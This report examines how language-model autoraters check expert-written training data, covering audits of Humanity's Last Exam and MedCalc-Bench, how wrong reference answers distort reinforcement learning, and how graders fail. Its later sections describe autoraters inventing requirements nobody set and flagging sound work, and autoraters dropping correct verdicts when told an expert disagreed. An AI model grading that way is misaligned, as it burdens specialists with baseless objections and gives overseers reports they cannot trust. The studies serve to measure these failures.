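# Using language models to check expert-written training data: methods, errors and bias

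## What an autorater is and how expert training data are checked

An autorater is a language model that grades or checks work. Many papers call it an "LLM judge". AI developers use autoraters to grade the output of other models. Companies that sell training data increasingly use them to check the work of human specialists, who write hard questions in fields such as medicine, law, mathematics and finance, along with answers and marking criteria. Developers then train new models on this material, so mistakes in it can carry over into the models.

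Each unit of the data, called an *item*, consists of a question and its answer, often with a worked solution or a rubric. A *rubric* is a list of criteria that a good answer must meet, and graders usually mark each criterion as met or not met. A *reference answer* is an answer that graders treat as correct and compare other answers with.

### Who writes the data and what it costs

Expert-level items are those that take professional or postgraduate knowledge to write. The journalist Josh Dzieza explains the demand for them in a feature published in Chinese translation on 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Models could learn programming by trial and error because running code shows whether it works, but a financial analysis or an advertisement can't be tested that way. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down in detail what good work in their field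 looks like.

Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers. Some write rubrics and others grade the rubrics. Others write the ideal response (the "golden output") or a "reasoning trace", which spells out each step towards it as a chatbot would when thinking aloud. Sometimes the client wants only "stumpers", questions that current models get wrong. On one project, several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and criteria. Each item took hours to write, and other workers then reviewed it. The data companies sell human knowledge, so they all forbid their writers to use AI, but not everyone complies. One retail specialist used chatbots to help make a question harder after the time allowed for each task was cut from eight hours to three and a half.

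Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruiting platform, is one of the main firms in this business, alongside Scale, Surge AI and Handshake. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), said it had a network of more than five million experts and a valuation of $20 billion. Not all of them are specialists. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) reprints a Mercor recruiting email that offers "generalists" work writing prompts and reference answers and grading model output.

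Most of the expense is people's time. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to reporting by The Information cited in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, and several put the price of a single training task at roughly $200 to $2,000.

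Review adds to the cost because only another specialist can do it. The best-documented case is a benchmark, which tests models rather than training them but is produced in much the same way. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. A task took a professional 8.6 hours on average to complete and went through an average of five human reviews, with a minimum of three. A founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while producing more tasks is the industry's main bottleneck, ahead of finding experts. Skimping on review can also be expensive. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, so a defective task can waste more money than it cost to write.

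Running a model costs much less than an hour of an attorney's time, which is the basic reason to use autoraters. Foody reports that Mercor already spends three times as much on running models as on employee salaries, but he does not say how much of that goes to checking.

### One item from writing to delivery

Suppose a clinical pharmacologist writes this question. A patient receives a drug by continuous infusion at 30 milligrams an hour. The body clears the drug at 5 litres an hour, and the drug spreads through a volume of 50 litres. At what concentration does the drug settle, and how long does it take to reach 90% of that level?

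The concentration is the infusion rate divided by the clearance, or 6 milligrams per litre. To find the time, the pharmacologist first divides 5 by 50 to get the rate at which the body removes the drug, 0.1 per hour. Dividing the natural logarithm of 10 by that rate would give the correct answer, about 23 hours, but the pharmacologist presses the wrong key, takes the common logarithm, and writes down 10 hours. As a result, one criterion in the rubric requires "10 hours".

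An autorater could first be used *while the expert is writing*. Scale has described such a tool, built on a system in which several models debate the answer. The models work through the problem themselves, and if their result differs from the writer's, the tool suggests where the mistake may lie. It never gives the right answer, to avoid biasing the writer. In this example, it might suggest rechecking the logarithm. On one of Scale's internal projects, 15% of contributors engaged with the suggestions, and 87% of those went from a wrong answer to the right one. This is encouraging, but it covers only the contributors who engaged, and Scale gives no figure for people who abandoned a correct answer because of the tool.

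If the pharmacologist ignores the hint, the next check comes after submission. Some checks at this stage are close to clerical. OpenAI's models screened every GDPval submission for missing files, tasks that did not belong to the stated occupation, and tasks that looked too simple. Patwardhan and colleagues told their experts to treat this feedback as a suggestion, and the models could not alter a task. Other checks concern the wording of the rubric. For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a model checked expert-written criteria for faults such as ambiguity or two claims in one line. People used its flags only to decide what to look at first. An expert then kept, rewrote, split, merged or deleted each flagged criterion, and a second reviewer ran the model again on the result. Most rubrics needed two or three rounds.

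An autorater can also check an expert's judgement. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, had clinicians mark whether answers by three models met each criterion of a medical rubric. The three models then acted as autoraters and marked the same criteria. If at least two of them disagreed with the clinician, the clinician reviewed the criterion again and made the final decision.

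The last opportunity is *before delivery* to the customer. At Scale, two experts solve each problem independently, discuss it if they disagree, and pass it on to a final human check. Scale placed its autorater just before that check, and the share of items that the final reviewers flagged fell from 9% to 1%. Scale reported these figures about its own product, and they count flags rather than errors. Errors may have fallen by less, because reviewers who know that an item has passed an automatic check may read it less closely.

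### The forms of grading

The simplest way to use an autorater is to ask it to score one item, say from 1 to 5. GDPval's human reviewers rated whole tasks on such a scale. A model can do the same, but a score of 4 has no fixed meaning.

Asking the grader to pick the better of two pieces of work, or call a tie, avoids this. Patwardhan and colleagues used such comparisons as their main measure. Experts compared unlabelled deliverables from people and models, and each comparison took them over an hour. An automatic grader that the team trained for the same job agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. However, a comparison only ranks the two answers, so the better one may still be wrong.

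A rubric breaks the judgement into small yes/no decisions. Expert tasks tend to need many. *Xpertbench* (2026) has 15 to 40 for most tasks, and the five clinical cases of Ismail and colleagues have between 25 and 62. The clinicians gave each criterion a weight, from 1 for trivial to 5 for critical. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. Suppose the pharmacologist's rubric gives 5 points for the concentration, 5 for the time, 3 for the method and 1 for correct units. An answer that gets everything right except the time scores 9 out of 14, or 64%.

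Language models also help write some rubrics. For *Xpertbench*, they wrote a first draft from the prompt and the expert's reference answer, the experts developed the criteria from that draft, and at least one other expert in the field reviewed the criteria.

Finally, an autorater can grade an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. It then only has to decide whether the two mean the same thing, for instance whether "just under a day" matches "23 hours". This is much easier than solving the problem, but the grade is reliable only if the reference is correct.

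An autorater checking an expert's item can't rely on the reference answer, because that answer may be wrong. In the infusion problem, it has no trusted "23 hours" to compare with. It has to work out its own answer or follow the expert's solution line by line to find the bad step.

### Checking the data and grading a model's output

The same language model, with much the same prompt, may check an item before it is used for training and later grade attempts at it during reinforcement learning, which Barber and Denain found to be the main way labs use such tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained attempts a task, often many times. A grader scores each attempt, either by running a test or by having a language model apply the rubric. Training then adjusts the model to make the strategies behind high-scoring attempts more likely.

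During training, the grader scores a model's answers against the item. If the pharmacologist's mistake is still in the item, a model that correctly answers "23 hours" will score 64%, and one that makes the same mistake with the logarithm will score 100%. A better grader would not help, because even one that applied the rubric perfectly would reward the mistake.

When an expert and an autorater disagree about a model's answer, the cause isn't obvious. In *APTER* (2026), a method for training models on expert-based rubrics, experts sort such disagreements into four kinds: the model's answer is really bad, the autorater misjudged it, the rubric for that question is flawed, or the general criteria behind the rubric are flawed. Each needs a different fix, and rewriting the autorater's instructions only addresses the autorater's misjudgments.

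A model's attempts at a task during training can also help check the data. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that they want a model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts at a task. If it never does, the task may be very hard or impossible, and one way to tell which is to have another person try to solve it without seeing the answer. A wrong reference answer can also make every attempt fail.

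### How much a flag is worth

Four rates describe how well an autorater checks data. The *base rate* is the share of all items that are in fact wrong. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong items that the autorater flags, and the *false-flag rate* is the share of sound items that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are in fact wrong. (Many papers use "recall" for the catch rate and "false positive rate" for the false-flag rate.)

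Take 1,000 items, of which 90 are wrong. The base rate is 9%, the same as the share that Scale's last reviewers flagged before the autorater arrived. Let the autorater have a catch rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 30%. It flags 72 of the 90 wrong items and misses 18. It also flags 273 of the 910 sound ones. That makes 345 flags, of which 72 are deserved, so precision is about 21%. In general:

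precision = (catch rate × base rate) ÷ (catch rate × base rate + false-flag rate × (1 − base rate))

On a test set in which half the items are wrong, the same autorater flags 400 of the 500 wrong items and 150 of the 500 sound ones. Its precision rises to about 73%, but only because more of the items are wrong. Such test sets are fairly common, and Scale balanced its own this way. They are a reasonable way to measure the catch rate and the false-flag rate, but the precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision in ordinary production.

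| Base rate | Wrong items per 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 150 | 73% |
| 9% | 90 | 72 | 273 | 21% |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 297 | 3% |

A precision of 21% can still be useful. An expert who rereads only the flagged items finds about one error in every five items, compared with one in eleven when rereading everything. The 655 unflagged items contain 18 errors, under 3%. But with nearly four out of five flags, a specialist writer is told that sound work may be wrong.

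Simple agreement figures also depend on the mix of cases. The autoraters of Ismail and colleagues agreed with the clinicians on 93% to 95% of 552 decisions. The clinicians had marked 341 of these as "not met", so a program that always gave that answer would have agreed with them on 62%. Cohen's kappa accounts for this by measuring agreement between two raters beyond what chance would give, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

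The bottom row of the table matters most for an autorater that works just before delivery. If earlier checks have brought the share of wrong items down to 1%, the same autorater raises 305 flags to find 8 errors, or about 38 flags per error. Its catch rate would probably drop as well, since errors that several readers have missed are likely to be harder to see.

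## How often expert-level data are wrong, and what the errors do to a trained model

The value of an autorater's flags depends heavily on the error rate of the data it checks, but companies that sell training data seldom publish that rate. Most of the public evidence comes from benchmarks, because outsiders can recheck the answers. Several groups have rechecked answers from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists in many fields wrote for Scale and the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

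### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected questions that models could not yet answer. The organisers tried each submission on leading models and kept it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 such questions, which human experts then reviewed. The reviewers did not have to check an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes, which isn't long for questions at this level.

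In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that contain no images. Its agent, Crow, which answers questions with citations, searched scientific papers for evidence for or against each reference answer. Independent specialists also took part. According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the first group at about 29% and describes its answers as "incorrect or misleading". That category is broader than "wrong", and a published paper can also be mistaken.

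The organisers then ran their own check, in which experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and with 15.4% across all subjects (Phan et al.). Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% seems to come from how much disagreement each group required to count an answer as bad. When the organisers counted every answer that at least one expert disputed, their figure rose from 18% to 25%. FutureHouse's method was probably closer to this stricter standard, since a single contradictory paper could count against an answer. The organisers also included health questions, so the two groups did not check quite the same material.

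In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 HLE physics questions that required several steps of reasoning. In 16 of them, the reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

These rates are higher than the 9% of items that Scale's final reviewers flagged on its own project before it introduced an autorater. HLE probably has a higher error rate than commercial training data, because its reviewers had so little time and because of how the organisers selected the questions. But it does show that answers written by specialists can be wrong.

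### Rechecking all 2,500 questions

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) reviewed the whole set in two stages, judging the question, the answer and the rationale (the author's written solution) separately.

In the first stage, outside experts judged each part. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the reference answer. Experts might re-examine an item if strong models consistently failed it, but the team did not treat agreement among the models as proof that an answer was right. Internal reviewers then accepted an item only if there was positive evidence that the question and answer were sound, and 668 items passed.

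The second stage dealt with items that looked faulty but repairable. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, fixing the question, then the solution, then the answer, without changing what the question was meant to test. Models generated further proposed repairs. Internal experts chose a version or combined several, producing 1,143 repaired items. The team could not settle the other 689 and released them as uncertain, with a note on the expertise each would need.

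More than 668 of the 2,500 answers were probably right, because some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the rationale and others fixed notation. The team also limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so an item in engineering or history could be marked uncertain just because nobody could settle it.

The models' scores allow a rough estimate of how many items had a more serious fault. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 scored 9.95 percentage points higher on the full set of text-only questions and 38.04 points higher on those whose wording or answer had changed. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up 9.95 ÷ 38.04, or about 26%, of the set. The scores of four of the other six models give the same figure. This estimate includes some repairs to notation and leaves out any errors among the uncertain items, but it is in the same range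 as the results of the audits by subject.

GPT-5.2's accuracy on the changed questions rose from 14% to 52%. Zhai and colleagues take such gains as a sign that faulty items had made the models look less capable than they were. This is plausible, but models had also proposed some of the repairs, so part of the improvement may reflect agreement between models.

The team sorted the defects into 19 types:

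| Part of the item | Number of types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 5 | Ambiguous wording, a false premise, missing information |
| Rationale | 10 | Circular reasoning, a missing condition, a rule applied where it doesn't hold |
| Answer | 4 | Incorrect, incomplete, too vague to check |

Most defective answers were incorrect, with the share ranging from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. In computer science, 95% of the defects in the questions were errors of notation or terminology that changed or obscured the meaning.

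Among the mathematics items that failed the first stage, more had an invalid rationale (66%) than an invalid answer (37%). Invalid rationales hardly matter in a benchmark, because graders look only at the final answer, but they matter more in training data, where the customer may be paying partly for the worked solution.

### Wrong, ambiguous and contested answers

A reference answer is *wrong* if it differs from the question's only correct answer. The "10 hours" in the infusion problem is wrong in this sense. Zhai and colleagues found a similar case in mathematics, where a general formula looked reasonable but gave incorrect values when they worked through small cases.

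An item is *ambiguous* if the question does not settle the answer. Yeadon and colleagues dropped three questions set in imaginary universes because the physical laws were specified too loosely to determine a single answer. Medical questions often have this problem when a patient's notes cover several weeks. A question may ask for a risk score without saying whether to calculate it on admission, when the patient was most ill, or at discharge.

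The question behind a *contested* answer may be clear to a specialist, but other specialists would use a different and equally respectable standard. One HLE question concerns Basquin's law, which engineers use to estimate how many times a material can bear a load before it breaks. Solving it requires assuming a maximum number of cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, but Yeadon and colleagues point out that one million is just as standard.

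Two clinical guidelines can give very different answers to the same question. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of converting a dose of methadone into an equivalent dose of morphine. Older US guidance multiplied daily doses above 60 milligrams by 12, while the current guideline uses 4.7. A daily dose of 80 milligrams converts to 960 milligrams of morphine under the older rule and 376 under the current one. Some US states still publish the older rule, so a clinician who uses it may be following local guidance correctly.

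A wrong answer needs correcting, and an ambiguous question needs rewriting. If the answer is contested, the author can name the standard in the question or accept more than one result. If an autorater labels all three cases "incorrect", an editor may replace one defensible answer with another and leave the ambiguity or disagreement unresolved.

How often reviewers can tell whether an answer is correct depends on the field. Of the mathematics items that failed Zhai and colleagues' first stage, reviewers could call the answer valid or invalid for about 96%. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they marked roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers uncertain. An error rate for law or history therefore probably depends more on who reviews the answers than an error rate for algebra does.

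Wrong answers can be hard to tell apart from contested ones. In speculative decoding, a "draft" model proposes text and a "target" model accepts or rejects it. One HLE question is what fraction of the draft's proposals the target accepts if both are the same model. The question's author answered "less than 1", because computer chips introduce tiny differences between the two sets of calculations. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. The author might reply that the original answer describes what happens on real hardware.

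### Why keeping only hard questions concentrates errors

Suppose the pharmacologist had submitted the infusion problem to HLE. A good model would answer "23 hours" and be marked wrong because the reference answer was "10 hours", so the problem would pass as a hard question. With the correct reference answer, the organisers would have rejected it as too easy.

A filter of this kind removes sound questions that models can answer and keeps nearly all the questions with wrong answers. Take 1,000 questions, of which 50 (5%) have a wrong reference answer. Suppose that models match 80% of the sound answers and none of the wrong ones. Of the 950 sound questions, 760 drop out and 190 remain. All 50 faulty questions remain too, so the final set has 240 questions and 21% of them are wrong. If *w* is the share of wrong answers before filtering and *m* is the share of sound answers that models match,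 then:

share wrong after filtering = w ÷ (w + (1 − w) × (1 − m))

The same filter does more damage as models improve, even if the specialists make no more mistakes than before:

| Sound answers that models match | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | 48 | 50 | 51% |

The assumption that models never match a wrong answer is a little too strong, because models and experts sometimes make the same mistake, and the filter then removes the faulty question. But if models matched 10% of the wrong answers, the 21% figure would fall only to 19%.

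HLE's filter was about as severe as the one in the 80% example, letting through under a fifth of the attempts. If every question with a wrong answer passed the filter, and the later human review removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate, an error rate of just over 3% among the attempts would have produced 18% in the final set. HLE's contributors may therefore have been more careful than the audits suggest. The same arithmetic applies when a customer pays only for questions that stump a model.

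One remedy is to check the hardest questions most carefully. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a benchmark whose organisers tried each question on five models and accepted it if no more than three answered correctly. After the final evaluation, the authors had to review every question that no model had solved. Contributors also had to write full solutions, which were not used in grading, and several found mistakes in their own answers while writing them.

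Labs prefer training tasks that a model solves at least once, and this preference acts as a second filter in the opposite direction. It removes items with wrong answers that the model never produces, along with some sound questions that are too hard for the model. But an item with a wrong answer that the model sometimes produces will pass, because it looks hard but solvable.

### How a wrong reference answer changes a model

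These surviving errors are a particular problem in reinforcement learning. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt at a question a reward, say 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, and compares that reward with the average for the question. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

If a model attempts the infusion problem eight times, six attempts might give 23 hours, one 10 hours and one 15. With the correct reference answer, the average reward is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, so each correct attempt scores 0.25 above average. With the pharmacologist's faulty answer, the average is 1 ÷ 8, or 0.125. The one attempt that took the wrong logarithm now scores 0.875 above average and the six correct attempts each score 0.125 below it, so training pushes the model towards the mistake.

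If no attempt gives "10 hours", every reward is zero. No attempt is above or below average, so the model learns nothing from the item, and the only harm is some wasted computing. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) uses this to divide wrong answers into "active" ones, which the model can produce itself, and "inactive" ones, which it can't. An absurd typing error is usually inactive, but a plausible slip that a specialist could make is more likely to be active, because a model could make it too.

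Researchers disagree about how much damage such errors do. Some earlier experiments suggested that models could learn mathematics almost as well from incorrect answers alone as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a random sample of 20 supposedly incorrect answers from the data behind one of these results and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different format.

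Zhu and Kang removed about 16% of the data for these reasons and trained a model on the rest. On three sets of mathematics tests, this model was 8.5% to 10% less accurate than one trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. With 10% of the answers wrong, which is closer to the rates in expert data, accuracy was only 1.5% lower.

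The wrong answers in this experiment may have been unusually harmful, because they came from the same base model that Zhu and Kang then trained and so were errors the model was known to make. However, training on random numbers was worse and left the model less accurate than it was before training. A dataset made up entirely of inactive errors is therefore clearly harmful, even if each error may be harmless on its own.

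*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports more optimistic results, which are consistent with the idea that some kinds of mistaken reward mainly slow learning. The two positions are partly compatible. If a grader makes occasional random mistakes, correct attempts at a question still earn more reward than incorrect ones on average, and the errors tend to cancel out. But a wrong reference answer produces the wrong reward every time the model attempts that question.

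Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors, using 600 items from BIRD, a dataset of plain-English questions paired with database queries. One researcher proposed corrections and a second checked them. They found errors in 372 of the items, or 62%. Across five base models, training on the original items gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. This is good evidence that human errors can harm a model, although few buyers of expert data would accept an error rate that high.

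### MedCalc-Bench: the same training with two sets of answers

Ye and colleagues ran a similar comparison in medicine and had physicians check part of the data. They used MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical value, such as a bleeding-risk score. The dataset has 10,053 training items and 1,047 test items, covering 55 calculations.

Language models and scripts, not specialists, produced the benchmark's reference answers. GPT-3.5 matched notes with suitable calculations, GPT-4 extracted the necessary values from the notes, and scripts written by the benchmark's creators did the arithmetic. The study is therefore much better evidence of how wrong answers affect training than of how often experts write them.

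In one item, the task is to calculate a patient's albumin-corrected anion gap, which doctors use to look for excess acid in the blood. The calculation starts with sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate, here 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, and then adds 2.5 × (4 − albumin). The notes give no albumin level. GPT-4 used the haemoglobin level of 17.1 in its place and got −2.75. The right response was that the notes don't contain enough information to calculate the value.

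Ye and colleagues first audited the test items using Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to web search. They gave the model the notes, the question, the reference answer and the details of how the benchmark's creators had derived that answer. They ran this check five times per item and flagged the item if at least four runs found a clinically meaningful error. They flagged 279 items, or 26.6%. A physician picked seven of these from his own specialty and agreed with all seven flags.

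The second step was *blind recomputation*. The same model, which could now also run code, was given only the notes and the question. It had to work out the answer from scratch or reply that the information was insufficient. Ye and colleagues again ran it five times and generally accepted a new answer if at least four runs agreed. They obtained new answers for 887 of the 1,047 test items. In 220 cases the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and the model classified another 66 questions as having no computable answer. Together these make up 27.3% of the test set.

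The two rates are close, which is reassuring, but the same model produced both. If it misapplied a scoring rule, it could have repeated the error in both steps and all five runs.

For the third check, Ye and colleagues gave physicians 50 items chosen from those on which the original and new answers differed most. One physician worked on each item, usually without seeing either answer. The physicians' results agreed with the new answers on 37 items (74%) and with the original answers on 10 (20%).

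The recomputed answers were clearly better, although 13 of the 50 were still wrong by this standard. The original answer was acceptable in 10 cases, so 80% of the flags were correct for the most extreme disagreements. If the same were true of all 286 disputed items, about 229 of the original answers would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. Ye and colleagues' estimate of "at least 27%" therefore looks a little too firm, though there may well be more errors among the 160 items on which the five runs did not agree.

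They then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model, on the same 4,593 items in the same order, with identical settings. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recomputed ones. Both started at 28% accuracy on the 50 items the physicians had worked through. Near the end of training, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38.4% and the copy trained on the recomputed answers averaged 51.9%.

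Even the faulty answers improved the model, but by less than half as much. The 13.5-point difference is the effect at its largest, because the 50 items were the ones on which the two sets of answers disagreed most. On all 887 items with a recomputed answer, the first copy scored 62.6% and the second 71.4%. That comparison favours the second copy, because it was tested on the same kind of answers it was trained on. On three other medical tests, its advantage shrank to about one point.

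Part of the gap may come from learning when not to answer. The original reference answers always gave a value, so the first copy never earned a reward for replying "unknown". When ranking items for the physicians, Ye and colleagues counted every "unknown" as the greatest possible disagreement, which probably made such cases more common among the 50.

The test is small, with only fifty items, so each counts for two percentage points. With only one physician per item, the study can't show how often a second physician would have disagreed. Ye and colleagues also trained only one model, and a larger one might respond differently.

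Errors from scripts may differ from those of specialists. One script double-counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. A bug like this can repeat the same mistake across many items, and a model trained on them can learn it as a rule. A specialist who presses the wrong key makes an isolated mistake, which is probably less harmful, but one who writes 50 questions using an outdated guideline may do about as much damage as the faulty script.

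## How an autorater decides whether an answer is right

A single autorater can read an item and give a verdict, solve the problem itself, go through the worked solution step by step, search published work, run a calculation, or turn the claim into something a program can test. These methods rely on different evidence, so they miss different errors. The infusion problem shows how. Suppose the pharmacologist's worked solution reads:

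1. The final concentration is 30 ÷ 5 = 6 milligrams per litre.
2. The body removes the drug at a rate of 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1 per hour.
3. After *t* hours, the concentration has reached a share 1 − e^(−0.1*t*) of its final level. For 90%, e^(−0.1*t*) must equal 0.1.
4. So 0.1*t* = log 10 = 1, and *t* = 10 hours.

The mistake is in line 4. Because line 3 uses e, line 4 should use the natural logarithm of 10, which is about 2.3 and gives 23 hours.

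### Reading the item and giving a verdict

The method that takes the least compute is to give the model the question, the answer and the solution, and ask whether the answer is correct. *Variation in Verification* (2025) distinguishes autoraters that work out at least part of their own solution from those that only inspect the reasoning they are given. An autorater that only inspects could easily accept the solution to the infusion problem, because "log 10 = 1" is true of common logarithms, the units work out, and 10 hours is a believable time.

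Autoraters that judge answers directly tend to approve too many wrong ones. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), autoraters checked feedback that models had written on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. They recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on questions about medical images, and the models accepted 71% of wrong answers. The models were judging their own answers, so they probably accepted a larger share of errors than they would have in an expert's work.

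Asking narrower questions doesn't fully solve the problem. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) had models check multiple-choice questions against 19 rules of good question writing, one rule at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 23 models, reached a kappa of 0.53 with human labels on questions from AI benchmarks, but only 0.33 on university exam questions.

### How an autorater invents requirements

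Direct judging can also fail in the opposite direction, when the autorater holds an answer to a requirement that nobody set. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) traced this failure in detail in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*. Text-to-SQL means turning a plain-English question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. A company's models had produced 1,482 accepted pairs of questions and queries about a table of telecom customers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each query faithfully answered its question, using a description of the table and the first ten rows of the result. The audit began because analysts kept finding sound queries among those GPT-4o mini had flagged.

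Two of the researchers re-examined 234 cases, drawn mainly from the flagged queries, with some accepted ones for balance. They settled disagreements by discussion and judged 192 queries faithful and 42 unfaithful. An outside annotator who saw neither their labels nor the models' verdicts later agreed with them at a kappa of 0.85. The autorater had flagged 148 of the faithful queries, so false flags made up 63% of the set. It had also flagged 36 of the unfaithful ones, so its precision was about 20%. The sample makes the autorater look worse than it was in daily use, because most cases came from its flags. Its kappa was 0.04 on this set and 0.42 on 200 randomly chosen queries.

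About two-thirds of the false flags concerned supposedly invalid "grades". For example, one column contains the codes A to E, z and blanks, all of which are valid. When the results included an E or a z, the autorater often flagged the query for including invalid grades, as if only A to D were allowed, even though the question had not asked to exclude anything. The autorater also wrongly called for special treatment of blank values (27% of false flags), a row limit (14%) or a different denominator for a percentage (5%). These shares are rough because the categories overlap and a second round of coding merged most of the smaller ones.

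An autorater could make the same kind of mistake with the infusion problem by objecting that the question doesn't give the patient's kidney function, although the clearance figure already accounts for it. The pharmacologist would then have to explain why this professional-sounding objection is irrelevant.

Liu and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, all of which replaced most of the false flags with missed errors:

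| Prompt | False-flag rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 86% |
| Reason step by step | 4% | 29% |
| Define what counts as unfaithful | 11% | 42% |
| Leave out the preview of the results | 7% | 40% |
| Flag only a violated requirement stated in the question | 7% | 26% |

Of the prompt changes, leaving out the preview raised kappa the most, to 0.37, because it removed what had triggered the "grade" mistakes. Changing the model raised it much more. Qwen3.6-27B, which the company could run on its own hardware, reached 0.72 with the original prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.71.

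In the part of the audit closest to checking expert data, the researchers then ran four autoraters on 106 expert-written queries from the financial part of BIRD, the dataset in which Zhu and Kang had found many errors. Together the autoraters flagged 65 queries. On review, 27 of these contained real errors, 16 belonged to ambiguous questions and 22, about a third, were sound. One faulty query looked up a date in 1997 when the question was about 1998, and another returned the youngest person instead of the oldest. The autoraters commonly flagged sound queries for not first checking that some value, such as a year, exists in the database.

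### Anchoring on the expert's answer

*Anchoring* is the influence of a number or verdict on a judgement made after seeing it. An autorater that has read "10 hours" may generate a justification for that answer. In the infusion problem, it could divide 1 by the removal rate of 0.1 to get 10 hours, a standard quantity called the time constant. But after one time constant, the drug has reached only 63% of its final level.

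Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, measured what happens when an autorater sees the reasoning behind an answer. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 500 general-knowledge questions and got 23% of them right. Other models judged each answer, either alone or together with the reasoning. Their results work out to these rates:

| Autorater | Catch rate, answer only | Catch rate, with reasoning | False-flag rate, answer only | False-flag rate, with reasoning |
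|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 39% | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 9% | 44% |

Seeing the reasoning made GLM-4-32B, a weaker model, more likely to accept answers. It led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find many more errors but also to reject far more correct answers. If 9% of items were wrong, the share of Claude's rejections that were actually wrong answers would fall from about 43% to 17%. However, when DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, wrote the reasoning, every autorater became more likely to accept wrong answers. An expert's solution is probably closer to that case, since it is usually fluent and mostly correct.

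Autoraters can be swayed by a claimed expert verdict even when they have tools to check the work. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four autoraters tools to run code, query databases and inspect files, and asked them whether another model had completed a task. They then repeated the test with a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the autorater's first. The autoraters reversed up to 40% of their initially correct verdicts, depending on the autorater and the dataset.

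Brown and colleagues sorted these reversals into three kinds. In *over-trust*, the autorater investigated and reached the right conclusion, but then adopted the note's verdict. This accounted for 67% of the reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7. In the other two kinds, the autorater either invented evidence or a requirement, or stopped investigating at the first sign that supported the note. In a related test, a claim influenced Sonnet 4.6 most when the researchers attributed it to a domain expert and least when they attributed it to another autorater.

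Deference is a concern when checking expert data, because an autorater is often told or can infer that a specialist wrote the answer. Since most expert answers are sound, an autorater that always defers to the expert can still show high overall agreement.

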